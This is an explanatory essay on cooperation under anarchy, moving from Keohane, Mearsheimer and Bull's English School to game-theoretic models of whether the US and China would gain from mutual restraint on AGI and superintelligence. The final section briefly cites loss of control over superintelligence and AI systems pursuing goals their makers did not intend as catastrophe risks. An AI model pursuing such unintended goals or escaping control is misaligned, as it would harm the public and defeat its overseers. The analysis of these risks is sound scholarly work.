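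Specific reciprocity protects a state from exploitation, because the state can stop cooperating as soon as its partner does. But the partners have to agree on what counts as equal. Each tends to overvalue its own concessions, and a disagreement over who owes what can turn into a feud. Under diffuse reciprocity, members don't have to keep track of every exchange, and one can help now without knowing who will help it later. But a member can also take the benefits and contribute nothing.

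GATT combined bargaining between pairs of countries with tariff cuts for all members. Before 1923, the United States usually refused to extend a tariff cut to a third country unless that country made a concession in return, which required many separate bargains. Under GATT, pairs of countries with the largest stake in a product typically bargained over its tariff, trading one cut for another, and then extended the cut to all other members. Countries outside the agreement had no right to it, which limited free-riding without requiring every pair of members to bargain separately.

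### Linking issues: the Washington Naval Treaty

Governments can also make a deal possible by adding another issue to it. In issue linkage, a government makes its conduct on one issue depend on what others do about another. The link can be a threat, as with the semiconductors, or a trade.

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed to limit battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3 for itself, Britain and Japan. The Japanese navy wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%, since it feared a smaller fleet could not hold off the Americans in the western Pacific. Japan accepted the lower figure after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their fortifications and naval bases in much of the region, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without better bases nearby, the Americans would have found it harder to use their larger fleet against Japan. The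 United States also wanted Britain to end its alliance with Japan, and a separate treaty signed at the conference replaced the alliance with a promise by four powers to consult one another.

An agreement on the battleship ratio alone might have been impossible, but including the bases let Japan accept fewer ships without being less safe. The treaty required its members to tell each other when they began a new battleship and how large it would be. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so this was probably enough without inspectors.

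Because the parts of the bargain were linked, they could also end together. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits on battleships and the restrictions on Pacific bases both lapsed two years later.

### Do institutions only mirror power?

Mearsheimer argued in 1994 that institutions have no independent effect on how states behave. In his view, powerful states design institutions to suit themselves, so the institutions reflect the distribution of power and cannot restrain those states. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) helped keep the peace in Europe during the Cold War, but he attributed that peace to the balance of power between the two superpowers, which NATO merely reflected.

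There is much evidence that power shapes regimes, some of it from institutionalists themselves. Keohane describes how the United States kept British financial reserves low during and just after the Second World War, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for trade and money. Lipson notes that debtor countries asked for a permanent forum on debt and that creditors always refused, partly because they feared debtors would control it.

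Keohane and Martin (1995) did not deny any of this in their reply, *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*. They argued that institutions matter in combination with power and interests, so two situations with the same distribution of power can turn out differently if only one has an effective institution. They also pointed out that Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken, yet both were expanding five years later.

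Keohane and Martin rejected Mearsheimer's view that institutionalist theory is mainly about economics and cheating. If states prepare for the worst because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions, as realists expect, reliable information should be at least as valuable in security as in trade. States that trust each other not to cheat may still disagree about which of several workable agreements to adopt. An institution can make one of them the obvious choice, which helps when a repeated game has many equilibria. It can also give states that worry about relative gains some assurance that the gains will be divided evenly over time.

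Their remaining argument is less convincing. They asked why major governments spend money and prestige on institutions that supposedly have no effect, and suggested that Mearsheimer had to believe leaders were deluded. But a powerful state might invest in an institution because it is a convenient way to use power, which is close to what Mearsheimer claims.

Mearsheimer responded that institutionalism was no longer an alternative to realism and had been "swallowed up by it". The foreign policy analyst Justin Logan, in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, agrees and adds that institutionalism never was an alternative, because it starts from realist premises and ends with realist conclusions. The dispute is largely about labels. If institutions change what states do when power and interests stay the same, they matter to anyone designing an agreement, whether or not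 the theory is called realist.

A shift in power is a better test. If institutions only reflect power, they should change soon after power does. Keohane's theory predicts a long delay, since governments will hold on to a regime that would be hard to rebuild. The 1970s give him some support. The main trade and monetary organisations outlasted the period of American dominance, and the industrial countries' exports grew faster than their economies in every year except the severe recessions of 1975 and 1982–83. But the United States unilaterally broke the Bretton Woods monetary arrangements in August 1971, when they had become too inconvenient. It also remained the strongest economy throughout, so a realist can reasonably say that power had not shifted far enough to test the theory.

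### Does high compliance show that treaties work?

Keohane quotes the international lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all nations keep nearly all of their legal obligations nearly all of the time. Some scholars had concluded from high compliance that treaties need little enforcement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that governments may comply so often because they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

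Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements usually offer larger gains from cooperation, but they also create a larger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishment. A shallow agreement resembles Axelrod's game with a temptation payoff of only 3.5 points, where Tit for Tat would be stable even if the next move had just a fifth of the weight of the present one. Perfect compliance with such an agreement is almost no evidence that states would comply with a deeper one.

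This is a serious objection to using compliance rates as evidence, but it weakens Keohane's theory less than it might seem to. He was trying to explain why governments obey rules that go against their myopic self-interest, and compliance with an undemanding treaty is not an example of that. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also agree with him and Axelrod that cooperation depends on the consequences of defection. The disagreement is about how much reputation and better information can achieve when punishment is weak, and their argument gives reason for caution on that point.

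The depth of an agreement is difficult to judge because we cannot observe what would have happened without it. The Washington treaty looks deep, since its members scrapped ships they had already begun to build, but the American Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships anyway. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies turned to building those instead.

Keohane's discussion of protectionism offers stronger evidence. When American manufacturers wanted protection in the 1970s and early 1980s, import quotas would have been simpler and kept more of the profits at home, but they risked violating GATT. So American officials often persuaded foreign governments to limit their exports "voluntarily" instead. This took laborious negotiation and often left loopholes that let imports keep growing. It is hard to see why such a powerful government would have gone to this trouble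 if the rules had been irrelevant. But it obeyed them while undermining their purpose, so a count of violations would have missed much of the protectionism.

Researchers have also tried to separate a treaty's effects from governments' reasons for joining it. Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), studied Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade, and found that governments that had accepted the obligation were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these governments already differed from the others in ways Simmons had not measured. After adjusting for this statistically, von Stein found that the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins disputed the adjustment in *The Constraining Power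 of International Treaties* (2005). They compared governments that had accepted the obligation with similar ones that had not, and again found a substantial effect. They also pointed out that a treaty can attract governments inclined to comply and still restrain them later. Their method seems to be the right kind of test, but it needs many countries, some inside the agreement and some outside, so it cannot be applied to an arms agreement between two rivals.

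## How did Hedley Bull explain order among states without a government?

Keohane explains why a government might keep a promise it would like to break, but he takes for granted the practices, such as sovereignty and diplomacy, that let governments make promises to one another. Bull thought such shared practices account for much of the order in world politics. In the first three chapters of *The Anarchical Society*, he explained what it means for states to form a society and how such a society can keep order without a government.

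### System and society

Bull calls a group of states an international system when they have enough contact, and enough effect on one another's decisions, that each must take the others into account. He calls them an international society when they also recognise some common interests, and perhaps common values, regard themselves as bound by the same rules, and take part in common institutions. States can therefore belong to the same system without forming a society.

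Ancient Persia and the Greek cities were in this position. No Greek city could plan a major war without considering Persia, which might invade or pay one city to fight another. The cities shared a language, games and the oracle at Delphi, cooperated through religious leagues, and recognised rules that limited their wars with one another. But they regarded the Persians as barbarians, and Persia had no part in any of this.

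Ottoman Turkey fought European powers, and made alliances with some of them, from the sixteenth century onwards. According to Bull, both sides denied for about three hundred years that they shared any interests or values, and held that agreements with each other were not binding. European states accepted Turkey as a member of their society only in 1856, in the Treaty of Paris that ended the Crimean War. Bull thought Turkey perhaps did not gain fully equal rights until the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923.

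The Ottoman case also shows how hard the distinction is to apply. European governments kept ambassadors in Constantinople and made trade agreements with the sultans long before 1856. Bull did not count this as proof of a society, because governments can exchange envoys and sign agreements without believing that any common rule binds them. His distinction therefore depends on what governments believed, which historians have to infer from the governments' actions and justifications. Wilson (2012), in *The English School meets the Chicago School*, describes Paul Sharp's view that a society emerges from a mere system through diplomacy. This suggests a gradual change, which seems to fit the Ottoman record better than a single date does.

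### What order is for

Bull defined order in social life as a pattern of activity that sustains certain basic goals. A library is orderly in this sense if its arrangement helps readers find books, not just if it is neat. Any society needs some protection against violence, some assurance that people will keep their promises, and some stability in who possesses what.

States pursue the same goals in their own way. To limit violence, they try to reserve its use for themselves, spare one another's envoys, and accept some restrictions on when and how they fight. They uphold promises by treating treaties as binding, except when circumstances change fundamentally. They stabilise possession mainly by recognising one another's sovereignty over a territory and its people.

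Bull adds goals specific to a society of states, including the survival of the society, the independence of its members, and peace. These goals can conflict. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves. This kept the three in balance but ended Poland's independence. Peace among all states has never been the society's highest goal, and states have gone to war to stop one state from dominating the rest.

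Bull did not think that order should always come first. He warned that showing an institution promotes order does not show that it is desirable, and Keohane quotes this warning with approval.

### From common interests to working rules

Bull's explanation begins with states' common interest in the basic goals. A government may come to see this interest because it fears unlimited violence, because it calculates that others will restrain themselves in return, or because it values the goals for their own sake. But states also need rules that specify what conduct the common interest requires. Two neighbours, for example, may both want to avoid a war over their border and still disagree about where the border runs.

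Bull sorts the rules into three groups, which he calls complexes. The most basic is the constitutional principle that humanity's political organisation is a society of sovereign states. This excludes a world empire, a single community of individual human beings, and a war of all against all. Rules of coexistence set out the minimum that states owe one another, such as keeping treaties and staying out of one another's internal affairs. Rules of cooperation cover aims beyond coexistence, such as managing trade. Most of the regimes Keohane studied belong in this third group.

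Not all of these rules are laws. Bull thought that many began as working arrangements, became established practice, then acquired moral force and were finally written into a treaty. The law on diplomats developed roughly this way. Governments had protected one another's envoys for centuries before they wrote the present rules into the 1961 Vienna convention.

Bull lists eight things that have to happen for rules to work. Inside a country, the government does most of them, but states have to do them for themselves. The table compares how each is done within a country and among states.

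| Function | Inside a country | Among states |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Legislatures pass laws | States consent to treaties, and their practice creates custom |
| Communicating them | Governments publish laws | States show by word and deed which rules they accept |
| Administering them | Officials carry them out | States do so, sometimes through organisations they have set up |
| Interpreting them | Courts decide disputes | Each state judges for itself, unless the parties accept a court |
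| Enforcing them | Police and courts act | States help themselves, by force if necessary |
| Legitimising them | Politicians persuade citizens to accept them | Governments persuade one another |
| Adapting them | Legislatures amend laws | States agree on new rules or stop observing old ones |
| Protecting them | The state guards against threats to public order | States preserve the conditions in which rules can work |

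The arrangements for interpretation and enforcement are the weakest. When each side judges its own case, both parties to a dispute can sincerely claim to be obeying the law. Enforcement through self-help works for states that are strong or have strong allies. Changing the rules is also awkward, because a state that wants to change an old rule may have to start by breaking it, and other states cannot tell at first whether it is trying to reform the rule or just cheating.

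Legitimising has no real counterpart in Axelrod's model, where players need only care about their own scores. A rule is legitimate in Bull's sense when the members of a society accept it as valuable in itself. He knew that rules tend to favour whoever is dominant when states make them. But he observed that those who want to overturn the existing rules usually want better rules rather than none. Former colonies, for example, rejected the rules that had justified empire but insisted on sovereignty and non-intervention for themselves.

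### Five institutions

States perform these functions partly through Bull's five primary institutions. The first, the balance of power, exists when no state is strong enough to dictate to the rest. It prevents one state from conquering the others and turning the system into an empire, and local balances have protected small states from their neighbours. Bull argued that it creates the conditions in which the other institutions can work, since a state with nothing to fear from the others could ignore the law whenever it liked. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, finds that in Bull's own analysis the other institutions also do much to sustain the balance, for instance when diplomats form an alliance.

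International law states the basic rules and identifies sovereign states as the members of the society. Diplomacy lets governments communicate, negotiate and gather information, and it reduces friction between them. The great powers help keep order by managing their relations with one another, which includes controlling crises, and by using their dominance over weaker states. Their use of dominance can be very unjust, as when two great powers agree not to interfere in each other's spheres of influence.

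Bull's list also includes war, which he thought states see both as a threat to their society and as a way to preserve it. They try to limit who may fight, for what reasons and by what means, but they have also used war to enforce rights and restore the balance of power. For example, the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, with the authority of the United Nations (UN) Security Council, enforced one of the society's most basic rules of possession.

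Bull's five institutions can conflict with each other. If a state grows dangerously strong without breaking any law, its neighbours may think they have to attack it to preserve the balance of power, although international law gives them no right to do so. Bull accepted that maintaining the balance could require breaking the law, so the institutions together do not give states a consistent rule for every case.

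### Why states can live with anarchy

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in constant fear, with no industry, trade or settled property. Realists often apply the same reasoning to states. Bull replied that even inside a country, people obey rules out of habit, a sense of community and mutual interest, as well as fear of the government. He added that states differ from individuals in ways that make anarchy easier for them to bear.

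A person alone in Hobbes's state of nature would have to spend nearly all their energy staying alive, and couldn't keep guard while asleep. A state can keep some of its people on guard while the rest farm, manufacture and trade. Hobbes himself noticed that rival rulers protect their subjects' industry, and so spare them the misery of individuals who have no government.

States have also been much harder to destroy than people, who can be killed in a moment and can't be brought back. A war consisted of many separate actions, so the losing state had time to find allies or bargain, and it usually survived defeat. Even Poland, which had ceased to exist as a state by 1795, regained its independence in 1918.

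Individuals are also roughly equal in their power to kill each other, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by surprise or with help. Small states had no comparable power over large ones, so a great power did not have to treat every small neighbour as a mortal threat.

Bull recognised that nuclear weapons might remove the protection that time and size had given states. A nuclear attack could destroy a country in a single blow, and small states that acquired the weapons might be able to destroy stronger ones. He raised this as a question and did not conclude that order had become impossible. The concession is still important because it makes his view of anarchy depend partly on military technology.

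The comparison with individuals shows only that states could survive without a government. States that are hard to destroy could also survive in a mere system, so Bull needs the evidence about rules and institutions to show that they have formed a society.

### How much of world politics is a society?

Bull presented society as one of three elements of the states system. The others are war and the struggle for power, and loyalties and conflicts that cross borders, such as those of religion or ideology. All three are always present, but their relative strength varies. He thought the struggle for power was strongest when England, France and the Netherlands fought over trade and colonies in the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and that loyalties across borders were strongest during the earlier Wars of Religion. Bull warned against treating any one element as the whole, and criticised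 people who wrote as though the League of Nations or the UN were the main force in world politics.

Bull saw the states system as part of a wider world political system, which also includes businesses, churches, trade unions and political parties. Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's political vision*, argues that readers often miss this wider concept and, with it, how provisional Bull's conclusions were. Bull doubted that cross-border relations between private groups had become more important relative to relations between states. Humphreys considers this judgement untenable today, partly because companies and local governments now help set climate standards and market actors help regulate global finance. But he also cites research by Madeline Carr, which found that states still provide the main means of governing cyberspace, despite the privileged position of private American organisations. This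 seems to be a reason to add other actors to Bull's account while keeping his focus on states.

Bull was not confident that international society would last. He thought that ideological divisions, the revolt of non-European peoples against Western dominance, and the spread of the states system beyond Europe had left it precarious. In the last part of his book, he therefore compared it with the alternatives and concluded that the best hope for order was to stop its decline.

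### Obligation and self-interest

Though their vocabularies differ, both schools expect states to cooperate without a world government, and both give self-interest a large role. Bull wrote that international law matters because states so often judge that obeying it is in their interest. He did not think its importance depended on states obeying it against their interests. Keohane allows that shared values and internalised norms sometimes help produce cooperation, but says we can understand cooperation without them.

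In Keohane's account, governments obey an inconvenient rule after weighing the consequences of breaking it. In Bull's, they may also do this, but they can feel obliged to obey, and then they never seriously consider some options. Keohane also recognises that some rules work this way, and quotes the political scientist Oran Young's remark that it makes no sense for a chess player to refuse to accept the concept of checkmate. A player who refused would no longer be playing chess, regardless of any effect on their reputation.

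Buzan borrows another illustration from the philosopher John Searle. A wall keeps people out physically, while a line of markers keeps them out only if they accept it as a boundary. A banknote likewise has value only because people treat it as money. Most borders work more like the markers. States can defend their borders by force, but this would be exhausting if every neighbour ignored them whenever they were unguarded.

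Many different outcomes can be stable in a repeated game, and Keohane accepted that his approach cannot predict which one will emerge unless we know what institutions already surround the players. He also thought nobody had done the research needed to show how strongly reputation restrains governments. He cited two studies suggesting that governments that had defaulted on their debts did not pay higher interest rates afterwards. If defaulting does so little harm to a government's reputation, concern for reputation cannot explain all of the compliance we see.

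But Keohane also complained that scholars who stress shared meanings had no coherent research programme. Bull is especially open to this criticism because fear, calculation and shared values can all support the common interest in his account, so almost any case of obedience fits it. A state that breaks a rule usually offers an excuse, and Bull took such excuses as a sign that it still accepts the rule. But a government that cared only about its reputation would make excuses too. To tell the explanations apart, we need cases where a government could gain by breaking a rule and had little to fear from doing so.

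### The nuclear taboo

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation may be enough to explain this between two nuclear powers, but it explains less about wars in which only one side has them. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, although it lost tens of thousands of soldiers in each war and failed to win either.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2003), attributes much of this restraint to a norm against using nuclear weapons first. In her account, the norm adds to the disadvantages of using them and also changes how governments see themselves, because leaders come to believe that a civilised country does not use such weapons. Tannenwald thinks such a taboo can also shield other weapons from scrutiny by making very destructive conventional bombing seem acceptable by comparison. Her theory comes from a later group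 of scholars than Bull's, but felt obligation and legitimacy play the same role in both.

Fear of the consequences could also explain this restraint. American leaders may have feared that the Soviet Union would respond on its ally's behalf, that their own allies would be appalled, or that the weapons would do little against scattered troops. They may also have feared setting a precedent. Keohane generally discounts that motive, but a nuclear power could expect to suffer much of the damage from such a precedent itself. The historical record therefore does not show which explanation is right, and it is more useful to ask where the two predict different conduct.

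A government that calculates and one that feels bound by a taboo should differ most clearly when nuclear weapons would be useful and the user would have little to fear. The first should be willing to use them, while the second should still refuse. *Atomic Aversion* tested this on the American public with a survey experiment. It found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, with few features of a taboo, and attitudes depended largely on the weapons' military usefulness. This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. It is weaker evidence about governments, because the people surveyed had no real decision to make and had not spent their careers among officials who treat the weapons as a last resort.

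Smaller, more accurate nuclear weapons could provide another test of whether restraint rests on a taboo or on the expected harm. An analysis published by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes how the taboo could conflict with the argument that a small, precise nuclear weapon might kill fewer people than conventional fighting would. Restraint based on expected harm should weaken as the weapons become smaller and more accurate, while a taboo should lead people to keep objecting even when fewer people would die.

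The explanations also suggest different responses to a violation. Tit for Tat would answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack, which might restore deterrence. But this would also make nuclear weapons seem like a normal instrument of policy, and so damage the taboo. A government that wanted to preserve the taboo would do better to punish the attacker with sanctions, diplomatic isolation and conventional force.

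In practice the two kinds of motive probably support each other. Suppose a leader feels no revulsion towards nuclear weapons but holds back from using them for fear of horrifying the rest of the world. The leader's restraint is calculated, but it depends on other people believing that nuclear use is wrong. Keohane's theory can explain why this leader holds back, but only with something like Bull's can it explain why everyone else would be horrified.

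### Pluralists and solidarists

Bull's followers have disagreed about how much a society of states can do. Pluralists think states with different values can agree on little more than the rules of coexistence, so they give priority to sovereignty and non-intervention. Solidarists think states can agree on more ambitious purposes, such as protecting human rights, and act together to enforce them. Bull drew the distinction in 1966 and leaned towards pluralism in *The Anarchical Society*.

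*The English School in retrospect and prospect* (Wilson, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes humanitarian intervention as the main dispute between the two sides after the Cold War. Robert Jackson and James Mayall defended the pluralist position, arguing that leaders should be prudent and that international society should not become an association with a single moral purpose. Nicholas Wheeler argued that rescuing people from mass atrocities had become a legitimate exception to the rules against intervention and the use of force.

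States' reactions to two interventions give Wheeler some support. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and removed the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. Most governments condemned the invasion, and the UN General Assembly let the deposed government keep Cambodia's seat. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authority to stop attacks on civilians in Kosovo. The Council voted 12 to 3 against a resolution demanding an immediate end to the bombing. But Vietnam was an ally of the Soviet Union, while NATO includes some of the most powerful states, so politics may explain much of the difference.

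In the 2016 discussion, Yongjin Zhang explains how Buzan has tried to narrow the gap. Many pluralists fear that solidarism means replacing the society of states with a single community of individuals. Buzan replies that most solidarist progress has come through states, as in the European Union (EU) or in agreements on trade and the environment. He considers states more solidarist whenever they move from merely coexisting to cooperating for common purposes, which do not have to be liberal. Andrew Hurrell's example of reactionary solidarism is the Holy Alliance, in which the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia worked together against revolution after 1815.

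Buzan's definition makes solidarism much less alarming to pluralists, but Zhang considers it arguably too broad. It also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether outsiders may use force to stop a massacre. Two governments can cooperate on tariffs or pollution without answering that question, but a society of states still has to choose between its rule against intervention and the lives that breaking the rule might save.

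### Is the theory too vague?

Bull describes an institution as a set of habits and practices with common goals. Duffield, a political scientist, is therefore not quite fair in complaining that Bull discusses the institutions of international society at length without ever defining them explicitly. But the description is loose, and Bull did not apply it consistently. Wilson points out that Bull once called states themselves the principal institutions of their society. In one of his last works, Bull dropped war from his list of institutions and added international organisations, without explaining why. Other members of the school have listed as few as three institutions and as many as 26, and diplomacy is the only one that all the early members agreed on.

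According to a critical essay on E-IR, a website about international relations, Bull's chapters on the five institutions derive largely from Martin Wight's *Power Politics*, and his own contribution lies in the first three chapters, where he analyses what order is and how states maintain it.

Buzan accepts that the school's neglect of definitions is a shortcoming, but does not think it seriously weakens the school's position, because even regime scholars agree that such fundamental practices exist. Kalevi Holsti uses a tighter definition, which requires regular patterns of behaviour, ideas about why they are needed, and rules about what is allowed. By this test he rejects two of Bull's five institutions, the great powers and the balance of power. The great powers have undermined order about as often as they have managed it, and states faced with a rising power have sided with it or withdrawn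 into isolation about as often as they have balanced against it.

This is a serious challenge, since Bull thought that the other institutions depended on the balance of power. His distinction between a balance that states create on purpose and one that merely happens partly answers it. An accidental balance can still protect small states and preserve the law, but it is hard to call it an institution because nobody is following a practice.

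Wilson thinks that tighter definitions will not end the disagreement as long as scholars invent their own. He proposes starting from what diplomats and other practitioners treat as institutions, and building the concepts from their language. This seems right, especially if we want to use the theory for prediction. Someone who can add an institution to the list after the event can explain almost anything. We learn more if we name the practice in advance, along with the conduct that would show that states had abandoned it.

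### Is it too European?

In what critics call the school's standard account, European states developed an international society and later extended it to the rest of the world. Bull and Adam Watson edited a book about this process, *The Expansion of International Society* (1984). Critics object that the account treats other peoples as latecomers and makes conquest sound like admission to a club. Holsti includes colonialism among the institutions of the modern states system. Bull's list omits it, although European states practised it for centuries under recognised rules. Humphreys reports Mustapha Pasha's related criticism that Bull's discussion of Third World demands for justice does not adequately capture the legacy of empire.

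An essay on E-IR replies that the chapters of *The Expansion of International Society* give a more complicated picture than the standard account. Bull thought it absurd to say that ancient states such as China, Egypt and Persia became sovereign only when they joined the European society. The concepts also apply outside Europe. Buzan cites research on the Chinese states of 770 to 221 BC, which had sovereignty, diplomacy, a balance of power and rituals that served some of the purposes of international law. Later, a system of tribute to the Chinese emperor became an institution of a different international society in East Asia.

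These replies show that an international society does not have to be European, but they do not answer the complaint about how the present one came about. When Turkey joined in 1856, it accepted rules that others had made, and most colonies had no say until they became independent. This matters for Bull's explanation of order as well as his history, because he held that rules work partly through their legitimacy. Governments have less reason to feel bound by rules they had no part in making, particularly if those rules once served to justify ruling over them.

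## Would the states leading in AI gain from mutual restraint?

Reciprocity, regimes and shared rules can help two states keep an agreement only if both would be better off with it. In AI, the agreement would have the United States and China slow or stop work on the most capable systems. Most of the debate concerns two kinds of AI that developers hope to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could replace human thinking in most or all work that matters to the economy or the military. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

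Whether both governments would gain from mutual restraint depends on how each ranks the game's four outcomes. Analysts have described the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma and as a Stag Hunt, and some arguments for winning it imply that it is a Deadlock.

### Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the two countries. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

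A simpler model from RAND, the research organisation that also published Root's paper, gives the exact point at which the game changes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries, each choosing between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

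When both countries are cautious, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c, so it gains only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose coming first is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B), and a cautious country has a one in four chance (x) of coming first against an accelerating one. Accelerating alone then gains a country 0.25 × 8 = 2 before subtracting c. The countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if c is below 2, and in a Stag Hunt, where neither wants to accelerate unless the other does, if c is above 2.

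Deadlock cannot occur in this model. Two countries that both accelerate have the same even chances of winning as two cautious ones, but c is subtracted from each one's payoff, so they always do worse. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may differ in how much they would gain from winning and how much of the risk they could push onto others.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to ASI is a Stag Hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They start from two premises that advocates of racing already hold. The first is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about survival. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack an ASI project before it was finished. A state that lost control of its ASI would face something stronger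 than any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. Winning the race could therefore be nearly as bad as losing it, so each state would prefer that nobody raced.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could not avoid an attack by working in secret, because a project of this size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. A rival that expected to win might hold off, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Espionage does not help the leader either. If China could steal the research, it would keep up, and if it could not, it would have more reason to attack.

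This is a stronger reply to those who expect ASI to bring sudden dominance than to those who expect large but gradual gains from AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that if gains are gradual, rivals could keep up by developing and adopting the technology. Racing would then be less rewarding but also less dangerous, so ordinary technological competition might continue without either side wanting a treaty.

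*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for a state to have no reason to break a mutual pause. It sets the value of a mutual pause at zero. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from a catastrophe, and P the chance that whoever builds artificial superintelligence causes one. A state that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − P)W − PD, which is negative once P exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

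This threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because neither state loses while both pause. But the worse losing would be, the more trust a pause requires, since a state that pauses alone may lose.

The essay points out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it is not zero. A reader objected that leaders may value winning much more than the essay assumes, because they might hope that ASI would save them from ageing and death. A leader with that hope would accept a higher risk of catastrophe, even if most citizens would not.

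Babic and Wong (2026) also see a Stag Hunt, but in AI competition in general. They think the gains from cooperating include trade and avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. This version is easier to accept because governments can trade and prevent accidents while they keep competing. For the same reason, it doesn't show that governments would gain from a pause.

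### Is winning worth the risk?

Many people who want the United States to win the AI race think winning justifies considerable danger. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. Amodei argued the same year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", although he has since called for frontier development to slow down. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

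These views fit either a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock. To tell which one an advocate has in mind, we could ask whether they would accept a ban if they knew China would obey it. Someone who wants to race only because China might win should say yes, but someone who wants the power that comes with winning might say no, which would mean Deadlock.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how easily the two can be confused. Suppose American officials think that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build it. If they consider Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, they will build. But if a reliable treaty cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5%, they would prefer the treaty. They accept the 10% risk because they have no such treaty, so they are not in Deadlock.

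### One set of formulas, four games

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives formulas for the four payoffs that show what moves states from one game to another. Survival is worth Y to a country, and full control over AI is worth a further Z. If both countries pause or both race, each gets a share s of that control. A country that races alone gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is p₀ if neither races, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do, and a catastrophe destroys both Y and Z.

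At baseline, Y is 1, Z is 4 and s is 0.5. The three risks are 10%, 20% and 40%. The loss from racing is 0.8 and the loss from pausing is 0.2.

| Outcome | Formula | Baseline calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (CC) | (1 − p₀)(Y + sZ) − cost of pausing | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races alone (DC) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − cost of racing | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (DD) | (1 − p₂)(Y + sZ) − cost of racing | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
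| Pauses alone (CD) | (1 − p₁)Y − cost of pausing | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

With Gan's illustrative values, the two countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and 0.9 of that comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. But each country could gain another 0.7 by racing while the other paused. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z. The calculation therefore doesn't establish which game the two countries are in, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on unknown values.

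The other three rows of the next table, which are not Gan's, use the same formulas with different beliefs and keep everything else at the baseline.

| What each country believes | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| The risk is 35% if one country races | 2.5 | 2.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 | Stag Hunt |
| The risk is 60% if both race | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
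| It would get 90% of control in a race, and any race carries a 20% risk | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.88 | 0.6 | Deadlock |

The payoff from racing alone falls as p₁ rises, and it equals the payoff from a mutual pause when 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8 = 2.5, or p₁ = 34%. Above 34%, neither country gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping. The threshold is much higher than the 10% in the LessWrong example because a catastrophe is less bad here relative to the gain from winning. Surviving with half the control is worth 3 to a country, surviving with full control is worth 5, and a catastrophe is worth 0.

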